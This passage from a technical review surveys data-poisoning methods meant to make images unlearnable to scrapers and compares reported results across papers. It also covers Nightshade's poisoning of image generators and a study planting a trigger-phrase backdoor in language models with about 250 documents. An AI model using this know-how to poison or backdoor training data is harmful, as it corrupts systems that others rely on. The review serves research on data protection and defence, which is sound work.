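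Once a surrogate is trained, protecting a new picture takes only the 250 steps for that picture. Fowl and colleagues crafted their ImageNet perturbations in batches of 25,000 and note that this made no difference, because each perturbation is independent. But they altered pictures that their surrogates had trained on, whereas a platform's surrogate will not have seen future uploads. Attacks on trained models routinely succeed with pictures the models haven't seen, so the method should still work, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't report how much the poisoning weakens when the surrogate has trained on only 5,000 or 2,500 pictures, the range in which gradient matching seemed to fail.

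How the surrogate was trained can matter more than its architecture. Perturbations from four other networks left the attacked ResNet-18 with between 9.71 and 18.53 per cent accuracy, while perturbations from a surrogate ResNet-18 trained to resist adversarial examples left the attacked model with 81.79 per cent.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues push the loss in the opposite direction. Their perturbations make each training picture so easy to classify that the network has almost no error left to correct, and it learns to rely on the perturbation instead of the picture's content. Clean test pictures have no perturbation, so the model fails on them. The poisoner solves

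$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

by alternating between the two minimisations. For per-example noise on CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Train the network for ten steps on the pictures with their current perturbations.
2. Go through the whole dataset and move each perturbation 20 steps in the direction that lowers the network's loss.
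3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1 per cent of the altered pictures.

This procedure is poorly suited to sequential release, because each round needs the whole dataset and every perturbation can change until the last round ends. A platform could keep the final network and run only step 2 on later pictures, but Huang and colleagues do not report trying this.

The per-class form avoids the problem. The poisoner computes one perturbation for each class, adjusting it on each picture of that class in turn, and adds it to every picture with that label. Huang and colleagues computed the ten perturbations from 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and applied them to all 50,000. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 16.42 per cent accuracy, slightly lower than the 19.93 per cent with a separate perturbation for each picture. The other 40,000 pictures had played no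 part in the optimisation, so this directly tested whether the method protects new pictures. In a harder test, the perturbations came from ImageNet, with each CIFAR-10 class matched to a similar ImageNet class (zebras for horses, for example). Three networks still finished with around 10 per cent accuracy, although they learned some useful features in the first pass through the data.

A contributor then needs only the label and a short list of perturbations, but everyone should use the same list. Huang and colleagues made two lists and chose between them at random for each picture, to imitate uncoordinated users. Using two lists instead of one raised accuracy from 16.42 to 25.41 per cent under ordinary training. When the trainer also used strong augmentation, which varies contrast, brightness and other properties, accuracy rose from 22.89 to 56.20 per cent. Disagreement between contributors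 can therefore weaken the poisoning much more than the result under ordinary training suggests. With more lists, the noise would increasingly resemble per-example noise, but without the joint optimisation that makes per-example noise effective.

Huang and colleagues also tested perturbations that raise the loss, and concluded that these can't stop a network from learning when each picture has its own perturbation. The June paper's result of 6.25 per cent accuracy contradicts this. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps for each perturbation instead of 250, but Fowl and colleagues still reached 16.53 per cent with 50 steps. Augmenting the pictures during crafting doesn't explain the difference either, because leaving it out raised accuracy only to 6.96 per cent in a run with a similar optimiser. An unlucky random start may have contributed, but neither paper settles the question.

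### Patterns that no network has to compute

If a perturbation only has to be an easy cue for the label, a poisoner may be able to write one down without a surrogate. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, do this with a rule that calculates each value of the noise from the values before it. A version with a single row of pixels and two coefficients is

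$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2}$$

With β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = −0.5, the starting values 2 and 4 give 5, then 5.5, then 5.75. Other starting values give a different sequence, but in every sequence from this rule, multiplying three neighbouring values by −0.5, 1.5 and −1 and adding the results gives zero. For 2, 4 and 5, the sum is −1 + 6 − 5 = 0. A second class might use β₁ = β₂ = 0.5, which continues 2 and 4 with 3, and the first filter then gives −1 + 6 − 3 = 2. Filters of this kind are the basic operation of a convolutional network, so it can learn to tell the two classes apart very easily. The coefficients of each rule add up to 1, so its filter also gives zero on a flat area of the picture, which therefore doesn't hide the pattern.

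For real images, the rule works in a window of 3 × 3 pixels. The value in the last corner is a weighted sum of the other eight, and the window slides across the image from random starting rows and columns. Each class has eight coefficients per colour channel, so ten classes need 240 coefficients. To add a class, one draws random coefficients and keeps them if the matching filter responds strongly enough to the noise of the existing classes. To show how simple the signal is, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand so that it classifies the noise perfectly.

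The same ten sets of coefficients worked on three datasets. A ResNet-18 scored 11.75 per cent on CIFAR-10, 6.77 per cent on SVHN and 11.65 per cent on STL-10, which has larger pictures. The noise doesn't depend on any picture, so every picture in these tests was in effect a new one. A contributor needs the label and the shared coefficients, and can produce the noise in one pass without a graphics card. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that anyone can recover per-class noise by averaging the pictures of a class. Autoregressive noise has a different random start in every picture, which should make averaging much less useful.

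These figures are not directly comparable with those at 8/255. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limit the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 1 on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 would give a length of about 1.74, so their total budget is smaller, but single pixels may change by more than 8/255. Under the same limit, adversarial poisoning left 16.84 per cent and error-minimising noise 26.94 per cent. (One table in the paper has these two values the other way round.)

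Still simpler patterns can work. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave each class its own grid of 16 randomly coloured squares, which reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 15.75 per cent. Random noise, the same for every picture in a class, reduced accuracy to 18.45 per cent on a ResNet-18 but only to 81.98 per cent on a VGG-19. Noise that is perfectly linked to the label is therefore not enough unless the trainer's network can learn it more easily than the picture.

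### Reusing perturbations on pictures they were not made for

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, start from the problem that data arrive continuously on social media and a platform can't keep computing new sets of perturbations. They tested perturbations on pictures they weren't made for. One test moved perturbations to other pictures in the same class, and another moved them between classes (apparently moving each class's perturbations together to another class, since mixing them completely would break the link with the labels). A third put perturbations made for CIFAR-10 on SVHN's house numbers. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

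| Where the perturbations went | Error-minimising noise | Synthetic noise | Transferable noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own pictures | 15.88 | 14.07 | 10.67 |
| Other pictures in the same class | 30.74 | 13.59 | 10.16 |
| Pictures in another class | 30.15 or 33.91 | 13.15 | 10.90 |
| SVHN | 27.59 | 9.58 | 9.77 |

The paper gives two values for one of the tests. Error-minimising noise is less effective on any picture other than the one it was made for, although it still does considerable harm. Synthetic noise, an earlier method, remains fully effective when moved to another picture. It draws the noise for each class from a hand-designed distribution so that the perturbations are linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to tell which class a perturbation belongs to. This property depends only on the noise and the label, so the picture underneath hardly matters.

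Ren and colleagues wanted the same property in noise that a poisoner can optimise for other purposes too. For each class k, let σₖ be the average distance of its perturbations from their centre, and let d_{jk} be the distance between the centres of classes j and k. Their method lowers the average over all pairs of classes of

$$\frac{\sigma_j+\sigma_k}{d_{jk}}$$

which is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. They combine it with the loss from contrastive learning, a way of training without labels in which the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture. Error-minimising noise has almost no effect on a scraper that first trains this way, leaving 89.79 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 90.04 for clean data. The transferable noise left 52.38 per cent, so it gives partial protection.

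Making the perturbations still requires alternating optimisation over one whole dataset, but only once. After that, a contributor takes a perturbation from the stock for the right class. When the stock runs out, Ren and colleagues mix two perturbations from one class to get another for that class, or two from different classes to get one for a new class. Each mixture is a weighted average, so it stays within the same ±8/255 bound as the originals.

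### When the trainer uses different labels

All these methods assume that the poisoner knows how the trainer will label the pictures. But a platform may label a photo "cat" while a scraper labels it "animal" or sorts it by breed. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) tests the effect of such a mismatch by making perturbations with the labels that an ImageNet surrogate predicts, then training on the dataset's own labels. On 37 classes of pet photographs, a ResNet-18 reached 62.31 per cent accuracy when trained on clean data, and still reached between 50.86 and 54.70 per cent when trained on data perturbed by each of five earlier methods, including adversarial poisoning and error-minimising noise.

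The method proposed there uses no labels. A surrogate turns every picture into a vector of features, and K-means, a standard algorithm, divides the vectors into ten clusters. For each cluster, the poisoner trains a small network to produce one perturbation that moves the cluster's pictures towards the centre of a different cluster. With an ImageNet surrogate, this lowered accuracy on the pet photographs to 12.21 per cent. With CLIP, a public model trained on over 400 million pairs of images and text, it lowered accuracy to 4.69 per cent. The effect was weaker on 100 ImageNet classes, where accuracy was 39.78 per cent with the CLIP version and 77.76 per cent with clean data. On two commercial training services, tested with photographs of cars, the strongest version lowered accuracy from 48.45 to 22.47 per cent (Microsoft Azure) and from 83.74 to 11.49 per cent (Baidu's PaddlePaddle). The bound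 on the perturbations was 16/255, twice the usual one.

A platform could in principle protect a new upload by finding the nearest of the ten cluster centres and adding that cluster's perturbation. *Unlearnable Clusters* doesn't test this in its main experiments, which cluster each whole dataset before altering it. There is some indirect evidence that the noise carries over to pictures the model has not trained on. When the experimenters altered the test pictures too, the poisoned model classified over 60 per cent of them correctly, although it failed on clean ones. However, the old clusters might no longer fit if users began uploading a very different kind of picture.

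### A generator that produces the noise

*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stored perturbations with a generator, a small network that takes a picture and returns the perturbation for it. Training alternates between the generator and a surrogate classifier, much as in error-minimising noise, but the trained generator can process any picture, including one that did not exist during training. Labels are used only in the training loss, and at release the generator needs neither the label nor the surrogate. It has about 90,000 parameters, compared with 11 million in a ResNet-18, and takes 0.004 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture in batches of 512. Training for 50 epochs at the reported speed would take about 18 minutes on one graphics card.

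The design responds to a weakness in earlier noise, which depends mostly on fine detail that a trainer can remove with a low-pass filter, a form of blurring. When Cai and colleagues filtered the altered pictures before training, a ResNet-18 reached 52.16 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Ren and colleagues' transferable noise and 54.16 per cent with linearly separable noise. To prevent this, they delete a random band of detail, coarse or fine, at each step of the generator's training, so that the remaining bands must contain the cue for the label. Other terms in the loss spread the perturbation over all levels of detail and make the coarse and fine parts lead to the same prediction. Their noise kept accuracy to 10.13 per cent with filtering and 9.41 per cent without. When they left out the random deletion, accuracy with filtering rose to 57.35 per cent.

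The comparisons within *FUSE* need some caution because two of its tables give different figures for what appears to be the same test of error-minimising noise without filtering. One gives 16.42 per cent, identical to the per-class figure Huang and colleagues reported in 2021, and the other gives 10.16 per cent.

Perturbations are much less effective against trainers who start from a pretrained model. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of a CLIP model on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, and it reached 86.24 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.52 per cent when fine-tuned on clean ones. CLIP scored 79.21 per cent without fine-tuning, so training on the altered pictures still improved its accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

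A generator seems the most convenient option for a platform with daily uploads. However, the main experiments in *FUSE* apply the generator to the same datasets it was trained on, so they do not show how well it protects pictures it was not trained on.

### Requirements at the moment of release

The table covers the case where any preparation is complete and a contributor now wants to protect one new picture. The last column refers to pictures that were not used to make the perturbations.

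| Method | Full dataset | Surrogate | Label | Shared between contributors | Tested on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning | No | Yes | Yes | Permutation of classes, if class-targeted | Not reported |
| Error-minimising, per example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Reused noise is weaker |
| Error-minimising, per class | No | No | Yes | One perturbation per class | Yes |
| Autoregressive | No | No | Yes | Coefficients for each class | Yes |
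| Synthetic, linearly separable | No | No | Yes | Noise distribution for each class | Yes |
| Transferable | No | No | Yes | Stock of perturbations | Yes |
| Unlearnable clusters | No | Yes | No | Cluster centres and perturbations | Only indirectly |
| FUSE | No | No | No | Generator | Not in the main experiments |

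## Training sets in which only some contributors alter their data

In most experiments so far, the poisoner altered every training picture, but a real scraper's collection will nearly always contain clean pictures too. A platform that starts altering uploads today can't take back the copies that scrapers made five years ago. Some contributors have never heard of the technique, or don't want their pictures changed. Trainers also combine sources, so even a platform that alters everything it publishes supplies only part of the final dataset. Fowl and colleagues raise the problems of old copies and combined sources in their June 2021 paper.

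Old copies can keep coverage low for a long time. Suppose a platform has published pictures at a steady rate for ten years, a scraper has all of them, and the platform then begins to alter every upload. Coverage is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, after one year, 50 per cent after ten years and 90 per cent after ninety. Coverage rises faster if uploads accelerate. If the total number of pictures doubles every two years, coverage reaches 50 per cent after two years and 90 per cent after about 6.6.

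*Unlearnable Clusters* assumes in its main experiments that all the training data is protected, arguing that nobody has a reason to refuse a protection technique that works. That may be true of future uploads to a platform, but it doesn't cover old copies or data from other sources. The argument is also somewhat circular, because whether the technique works depends on how many others use it.

### A worse model, or worthless pictures

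A protector may want the trainer to end up with a bad model. A more modest aim is to make the altered pictures worthless, so that the trainer gains nothing by including them. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs two baselines. Let A_all be the clean test accuracy when every picture is clean, A_clean the accuracy from training on the clean part alone, and A_mix the accuracy from training on the clean and altered parts together. The first aim is to make A_mix much lower than A_all. For the second, it is enough that A_mix is no higher than A_clean. The fraction of the altered pictures' value that survives is

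$$V = \frac{A_{\text{mix}} - A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}}}$$

A V of 1 means the altered pictures are as useful to the trainer as clean ones, 0 means they are worthless, and a negative value means they do harm.

A network learns far more from the first few thousand pictures than from later ones. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, training on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures gave 82.30 per cent accuracy, 25,000 gave 92.48 per cent, and all 50,000 gave 94.56 per cent. If half the contributors made their pictures worthless, accuracy would fall by only about 2 percentage points. To do more damage without altering more pictures, they would have to make the altered pictures undo what the network learns from the clean ones.

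### Clean pictures restore most of the accuracy

The table compares adversarial poisoning, tested by Fowl and colleagues, with the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues. Both used CIFAR-10 and a bound of 8/255. All figures are clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Coverage | Clean part alone (Fowl) | With adversarial poisoning | Clean part alone (Huang) | With per-example noise | With per-class noise |
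|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 93.75 | 94.38 | 94.24 |
| 40% | – | – | 92.56 | 93.10 | 92.99 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | – | – | – |
| 60% | – | – | 89.77 | 91.90 | 91.10 |
| 80% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 84.30 | 86.85 | 87.23 |
| 90% | 82.30 | 85.34 | – | – | – |

Results for a mixture of clean and altered pictures can safely be compared only with the clean-data baseline from the same laboratory, because training on the same number of clean pictures gave 87.90 per cent accuracy in one laboratory and 84.30 per cent in the other.

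Neither method achieves the first aim. These perturbations reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy to between 6 and 20 per cent when they cover all the training data, but accuracy stays above 86 per cent when they cover only 80 per cent of it.

Adversarial poisoning comes close to achieving the second aim. Fowl and colleagues conclude that adding the altered pictures to the clean part doesn't significantly improve the model and often makes it worse. At 50 and 20 per cent coverage, it does make the model slightly worse. At 90 per cent coverage, however, it raises accuracy by 3 points, far more than the reported errors of about 0.1, which gives a V of 0.25. Similarly, on ImageNet, adding the altered pictures raised accuracy from 45.18 to 47.81 per cent at 90 per cent coverage and lowered it from 62.79 to 61.20 per cent at 50 per cent coverage. So the altered pictures keep some value when the trainer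 is short of clean data and most wants more.

Error-minimising noise protects less well. In every mixture that Huang and colleagues tried, the altered pictures improved the model, with V between 0.18 and 0.53. They argue that high accuracy on a mixture need not mean that the noise has failed, because a network trained on the altered 80 per cent alone still fails and the clean 20 per cent is enough for good performance by itself. This defence is fair if the aim is to withhold one's own pictures, but not if a platform wants to stop a competitor from building a working classifier.

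### Newer noise and the last tenth of the data

Cai and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with six methods, including their own generator, FUSE. They trained on mixtures with and without the low-pass filter that weakens earlier noise. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Coverage | Clean part alone | With error-minimising noise | With FUSE | Clean part alone, filtered | With error-minimising noise, filtered | With FUSE, filtered |
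|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.42 | 92.87 | 92.28 | 83.01 | 85.72 | 84.94 |
| 80% | 84.30 | 87.23 | 84.66 | 77.30 | 83.93 | 79.38 |
| 90% | 82.64 | 85.21 | 82.93 | 75.49 | 83.28 | 77.76 |
| 100% | – | 16.42 | 9.41 | – | 23.56 | 10.13 |

Without filtering, pictures altered by FUSE are almost worthless at 90 per cent coverage (V is about 0.02). But even FUSE, the strongest of the six methods at full coverage, does nearly all its damage as coverage rises from 90 to 100 per cent, when accuracy falls from 82.93 to 9.41 per cent.

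In Cai and colleagues' tables, the unfiltered results for error-minimising noise and for the clean part alone at 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent coverage are identical to those that Huang and colleagues published in 2021. Cai and colleagues appear to have reused them. If so, the small gap between FUSE and its baseline is between networks trained in two different setups.

The filtered baseline also looks too low. A network trained on filtered clean pictures scored 85.39 per cent with 90 per cent of the dataset and 90.41 per cent with all of it, although increasing the clean share from 50 to 90 per cent had added only 2.4 points. If the baseline is several points too low, the table overstates how useful the altered pictures are after filtering. In any case, a trainer with some clean pictures has little reason to filter, since filtering lowered accuracy for five of the six methods at 90 per cent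 coverage.

*Unlearnable Clusters* mixed clean and altered data by class instead of by picture. In a set of pet photographs covering 37 breeds, it left some breeds clean, altered the rest, and compared the result with training on the clean breeds only. The altered breeds contributed almost nothing, and the paper concludes that only people who adopt the technique are protected. This test is easier for the protector than random mixing because the trainer has no clean pictures of the altered breeds, so the network can learn those breeds only from altered pictures.

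### Why a few clean pictures outweigh many altered ones

Gradient matching gives a rough idea of why coverage matters so much. Let c be the coverage, and suppose that the altered pictures have an average gradient of length ℓₐ whose cosine with the target gradient T is ρ. The clean pictures have an average gradient of length ℓ_c that points roughly the opposite way to T. Averaged over the mixture, the component of the training gradient along T is

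$$c\,\rho\,\ell_a - (1-c)\,\ell_c$$

Training moves the model in the poisoner's direction only while this is positive, which requires

$$\frac{c}{1-c} > \frac{\ell_c}{\rho\,\ell_a}$$

If the lengths are equal and ρ is 0.5, coverage must exceed 67 per cent. But the altered pictures contain an easy cue for their label, so the network soon fits them and their gradients shrink. If ℓₐ falls to a tenth of ℓ_c, the required coverage rises to 95 per cent. From then on, the clean pictures supply most of the gradient, and the network learns from them what cats and dogs look like.

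The percentages are only illustrative because this calculation treats ρ as fixed and covers a single step. Huang and colleagues similarly explain that, with per-example noise, pictures with low error can have little effect on the network, while those with normal or high error influence it more.

### When one person's pictures are a whole class

Poisoning can affect a small share of a dataset but all of one class. Huang and colleagues altered only the birds in CIFAR-10. When every bird carried the same per-class noise, the trained network misclassified almost all clean birds but learned the other nine classes about as well as before. It seldom mistook other classes for birds. Cai and colleagues found the same with FUSE, which reduced accuracy on birds to nearly zero.

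In another test, Huang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compute noise for images of ships, then added the altered images to CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. Early in training the network recognised 60 per cent of clean ship images, perhaps because ships share features with some of those classes, but by the end it could not recognise them. Stopping training early might have preserved some of that accuracy.

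In face recognition, each person is a class. Huang and colleagues added noise to the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in WebFace. They computed the noise with photographs of 100 celebrities from a different collection. The trained network identified clean photographs of the 50 people 16 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues repeated the test with class-targeted adversarial poisoning and got 8 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they computed their noise on a network already trained on WebFace.

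This is the best evidence that a small group can protect itself without waiting for others to join. However, the training set contained no clean photographs of the 50 people. If a scraper's database already holds someone's old holiday pictures, only some of the photographs in their class will be altered, and the results for mixtures suggest that the clean ones could restore much of the model's accuracy on that class. Neither paper tests how many clean photographs of one person are enough to do this.

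Second, the protection applies to a network that picks a name from a fixed list, but a system that compares face vectors can learn from other people's photographs. Huang and colleagues found that such a system worked well on the protected people, though less well than on the rest. WebFace still contained 10,525 clean identities, and they cite earlier work in which 2,622 were enough to train a good system. The system failed only when they altered the photographs of all 10,575 people. Its score for telling matching pairs from non-matching ones then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is chance.

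### Perturbations designed for partial coverage

Two recent methods are meant to make altered pictures harmful even when the trainer also has clean ones. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) suggest that earlier methods fail on mixtures of clean and altered pictures because the trainer lowers the loss on clean pictures while the poisoner tries to raise it on other clean pictures of the same kind. Their method, first published in 2024, is instead designed to push the model toward a particular set of bad parameters.

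The poisoner trains two surrogates side by side, both partly on a set of clean pictures that stands in for the trainer's clean data. The first also trains on the altered pictures with correct labels. The second, the "destination model", trains on the same pictures unaltered but with random wrong labels. After each training step, the poisoner adjusts the perturbations to reduce

$$d = \frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_{t}\|^2}$$

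where θ and θ^des are the parameters of the first and second surrogates. The numerator measures how far apart the two are after the step. Dividing by the distance that the destination model has just moved keeps the measure useful late in training, when the steps are small. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Bound | 20% coverage | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
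| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

When each pixel can change by up to 25/255, the attack is much stronger than the seven earlier methods that Yu and Sakuma tested, which left at least 86 per cent accuracy at 80 per cent coverage. But that limit is about a tenth of the range from black to white and three times the usual bound of 8/255, at which the attack hardly works.

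Yu and Sakuma give only one clean baseline accuracy, 94.2 per cent, rather than one for each coverage, so their results don't show how well the trainer would have done with the clean pictures alone. In the test with 80 per cent coverage, the experimenters set aside a stand-in set as large as the altered one, so the trainer could have had at most about 5,600 clean pictures. Fowl and colleagues got 82.30 per cent from 5,000 clean pictures, which suggests that the altered pictures helped the trainer considerably at the smaller bound, 8/255, where accuracy was 90.9 per cent. At 25/255 the same comparison suggests that they did harm, since the trainer would have done better to discard them.

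The method doesn't need the trainer's actual clean pictures. Knowing them lowered accuracy only from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. Yu and Sakuma argue that requiring 40 per cent coverage isn't excessive, because to get below it a trainer would have to find more clean data than the protected dataset contains. This is a reasonable argument for the owner of a large dataset, but it doesn't help a photographer with 500 pictures in a scraped collection of a million.

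Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, report a much stronger effect at 8/255. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero only if some inputs could belong to more than one class:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_k p(y=k\mid x)\,\big]$$

The method estimates the probabilities for each picture by a weighted vote of the other pictures, in which similar pictures count more. It then adjusts the perturbations to make the votes less decisive. Pictures that must stay clean still count in the votes, but the method does not alter them.

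A model trained only on the clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16 per cent accuracy. Adding a half altered by an existing method raised accuracy to 92.51 per cent, while adding a half altered by the new method lowered it to 69.68 per cent. Fully clean data gave 95.12 per cent, so V, the gain from the altered half divided by the gain from a clean half, is 0.34 for the existing method and −5.4 for the new one. Yu and Sakuma needed a perturbation bound of 25/255 for comparable damage.

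The theory doesn't explain this result as well as the title implies. Zhang and colleagues prove that the perturbations won't lower the *estimated* Bayes error, and on CIFAR-10 the estimate rises from 0.06 to 0.25. But they measure similarity between pictures in the feature space of one network, a ResNet-18. People can still label the altered pictures correctly, so the true Bayes error can hardly have changed, and another network could in principle learn features that separate the classes. The method is also weaker than most others when the whole dataset is altered, leaving 28.12 per cent accuracy. It would be unusual for the same method to be by far the strongest on a half-altered dataset, so the 69.68 per cent needs independent replication. A contributor would also find the method hard to use, because the optimisation includes the unaltered pictures, which mostly belong to other people.

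### How large a group needs to be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies what a group of users can achieve by changing their data according to a common plan. The group supplies a share α of the training data. Each member adds a signal to their input, turning x into g(x), and gives it the label y*. The group succeeds on an input x if the trained model returns y* for g(x).

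For a trainer who finds the best possible classifier, a short argument gives the share needed. Let P₀ be the distribution of ordinary data and P̃ the distribution of inputs with the signal added. At an input x that carries the signal, the group contributes a weight of αP̃(x) to the label y*. Everyone else's data can favour another label by at most (1−α)ΔP₀(x), where Δ is at most 1 and measures how strongly ordinary data at such inputs prefer that other label. The classifier returns y* wherever the group's weight is larger. The group's success rate S is then at least

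$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

where ξ is the share of ordinary data that carries the signal by accident. With Δ = 1 and a signal that appears in one ordinary example in a thousand, a group of 1 per cent is guaranteed a success rate of 90 per cent. A group of 0.1 per cent is guaranteed almost nothing. With a signal that never appears in ordinary data, ξ is zero and the bound doesn't depend on the size of the group at all.

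Photo contributors often can't choose the label. If members can add the signal only to examples that already have the label y*, the guarantee becomes

$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-p}{p\,\alpha}\,\xi$$

where p is the lowest probability of y* at any input. For p = 0.1 and the same signal, a group of 1 per cent is guaranteed only 10 per cent success, and a group of 10 per cent is guaranteed 91 per cent. Hardt and colleagues compared the theory with more than 2,000 training runs of a language model that predicts skills from freelancers' résumés. They found a close match, and concluded that very small groups can exert significant control.

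Availability poisoning is the opposite extreme. The protector wants errors on ordinary clean pictures, and everyone else supplies correct examples of those, so ξ in the bound is 1. If the labels are unambiguous, the best possible classifier follows the majority at each input, so a group would need more than half the data even if it could write false labels freely. A real network falls short of that classifier and can learn a false cue from altered pictures and apply it to clean ones. Still, the comparison shows why groups of 1 per cent can plant a signal but cannot ruin a classifier.

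### Groups that don't coordinate

Several groups may act on the same training set without knowing about one another. In the model above, two groups with different signals barely interact. If they use the same signal with different labels, only the larger group succeeds. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested such interactions on text classifiers and recommender systems. A second group reduced the first group's effectiveness by as much as 75 per cent.

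The closest test for image protection is by Huang and colleagues, who found that mixing two lists of per-class noise weakened the protection. They also tried keeping one list and adding random noise to each picture. Under ordinary training, accuracy was then 14.94 per cent, slightly lower than the 16.42 per cent with the list alone. With strong augmentation, it was 30.40 per cent, compared with 56.20 per cent for the two lists. Contributors can therefore vary their perturbations a good deal as long as they share an underlying pattern.

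The experiments above don't combine different methods, such as adversarial poisoning by some users and error-minimising noise by others. Such a mixture might still work, since clean test pictures contain neither method's cue. But each cue would appear in fewer training pictures, so the network would gain less by relying on it.

Artists who use Nightshade, a tool for poisoning image generators, need less coordination. The tool can, for example, alter a picture of a dog so that the generator's feature extractor processes it as a cat, while the caption remains "dog". In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) corrupted one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, with fewer than 100 such pictures when they trained it further on clean and poisoned pictures together. Their explanation is that even a huge training set contains few pictures for most individual concepts. A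 hundred poisoned pictures can therefore be a large share of the pictures for one word, even though they are a negligible share of the whole set.

Shan and colleagues also consider separate attackers who choose unrelated concepts. The damage from these attacks spread to related words, and once enough concepts had been poisoned, the generator lost much of its general ability to produce meaningful pictures. Independent artists can thus add to one another's effect by poisoning different subjects. Two artists who both altered pictures of dogs, one towards cats and the other towards cars, would be working against each other, because each would be training the generator to link "dog" with a different kind of image.

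### Why a backdoor depends on the number of documents

The results for language models contrast most sharply with those for images. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack counted as successful if a model produced gibberish in response to the phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

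The bound of Hardt and colleagues helps to explain this. Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so ξ is close to zero and clean data don't teach the model a different response to it. Adding another billion clean documents lowers the poisoned share but doesn't contradict the poisoned examples. Whether the model sees the association often enough to learn it depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents. In availability poisoning, by contrast, every additional clean picture of a dog teaches the network to recognise dogs and so counteracts the poison. A thousand altered pictures may ruin a classifier if they are its entire training set, but they would have little effect among a million clean ones.

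The same kind of noise can serve both purposes, but the requirements are very different. Huang and colleagues added noise to part of CIFAR-10, using one pattern per class, and then used the noise as a trigger by adding one class's pattern to test pictures from other classes. With adversarial noise on 20 per cent of the training pictures, the network assigned more than 75 per cent of these test pictures to the noise's class. Error-minimising noise had to cover at least 80 per cent of the training pictures to reach a similar rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that adversarial noise makes pictures harder to classify, so training focuses more on them and the network learns more of the noise.

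## Attacks on models that keep learning as data arrive

An online learner updates its parameters after each item or small batch, without waiting for the whole collection:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, z_t)$$

Here z_t is the item that arrives at step t, and f is the trainer's update rule, usually one step of gradient descent. The position of an altered item matters because later clean data may undo its effect, depending on how large the later steps are.

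### One update by hand

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard test their attacks on online logistic regression, among other learners. With a single parameter, each item is a number x with a label y of +1 or −1, the model predicts the sign of θx, and the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{y\,x}{1+\exp(y\,\theta_t\,x)}$$

Suppose θ is 0.5, the step size η is 0.1, and the next item has x = 2 and y = +1. The exponential is e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the step is 0.2/3.72 ≈ 0.054 and θ rises to 0.554. If an attacker changes x to −2 but not the label, the exponential is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, the step is −0.2/1.37 ≈ −0.146, and θ falls to 0.354. The altered item moves the parameter 2.7 times as far as the clean one because the model classifies the clean item correctly but misclassifies the altered one.

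A second item then arrives, again with x = 2 and y = +1, and nobody alters it. θ rises from 0.554 to 0.603 in the model that was not attacked, and from 0.354 to 0.420 in the one that was. The gap between the two models shrinks from 0.200 to 0.184, and more clean items like this one would shrink it further.

For a small change to item i, the chain rule gives the effect on the final parameter:

$$\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \theta_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}\,\prod_{s=i+1}^{T-1}\big(1-\eta_s h_s\big)$$

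The first factor is proportional to the step size when item i arrives. The product is the share of the change that survives the later updates. Here h_s is the curvature of the loss at step s, meaning how fast the slope of the loss changes with θ. An early item's effect has longer to fade, but many trainers take larger steps early on, so either early or late items could have the larger effect.

### Where in the stream to attack

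Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker alter at most K items in a stream of T. With E(w) for the classification error of a model with parameters w, the attacker maximises

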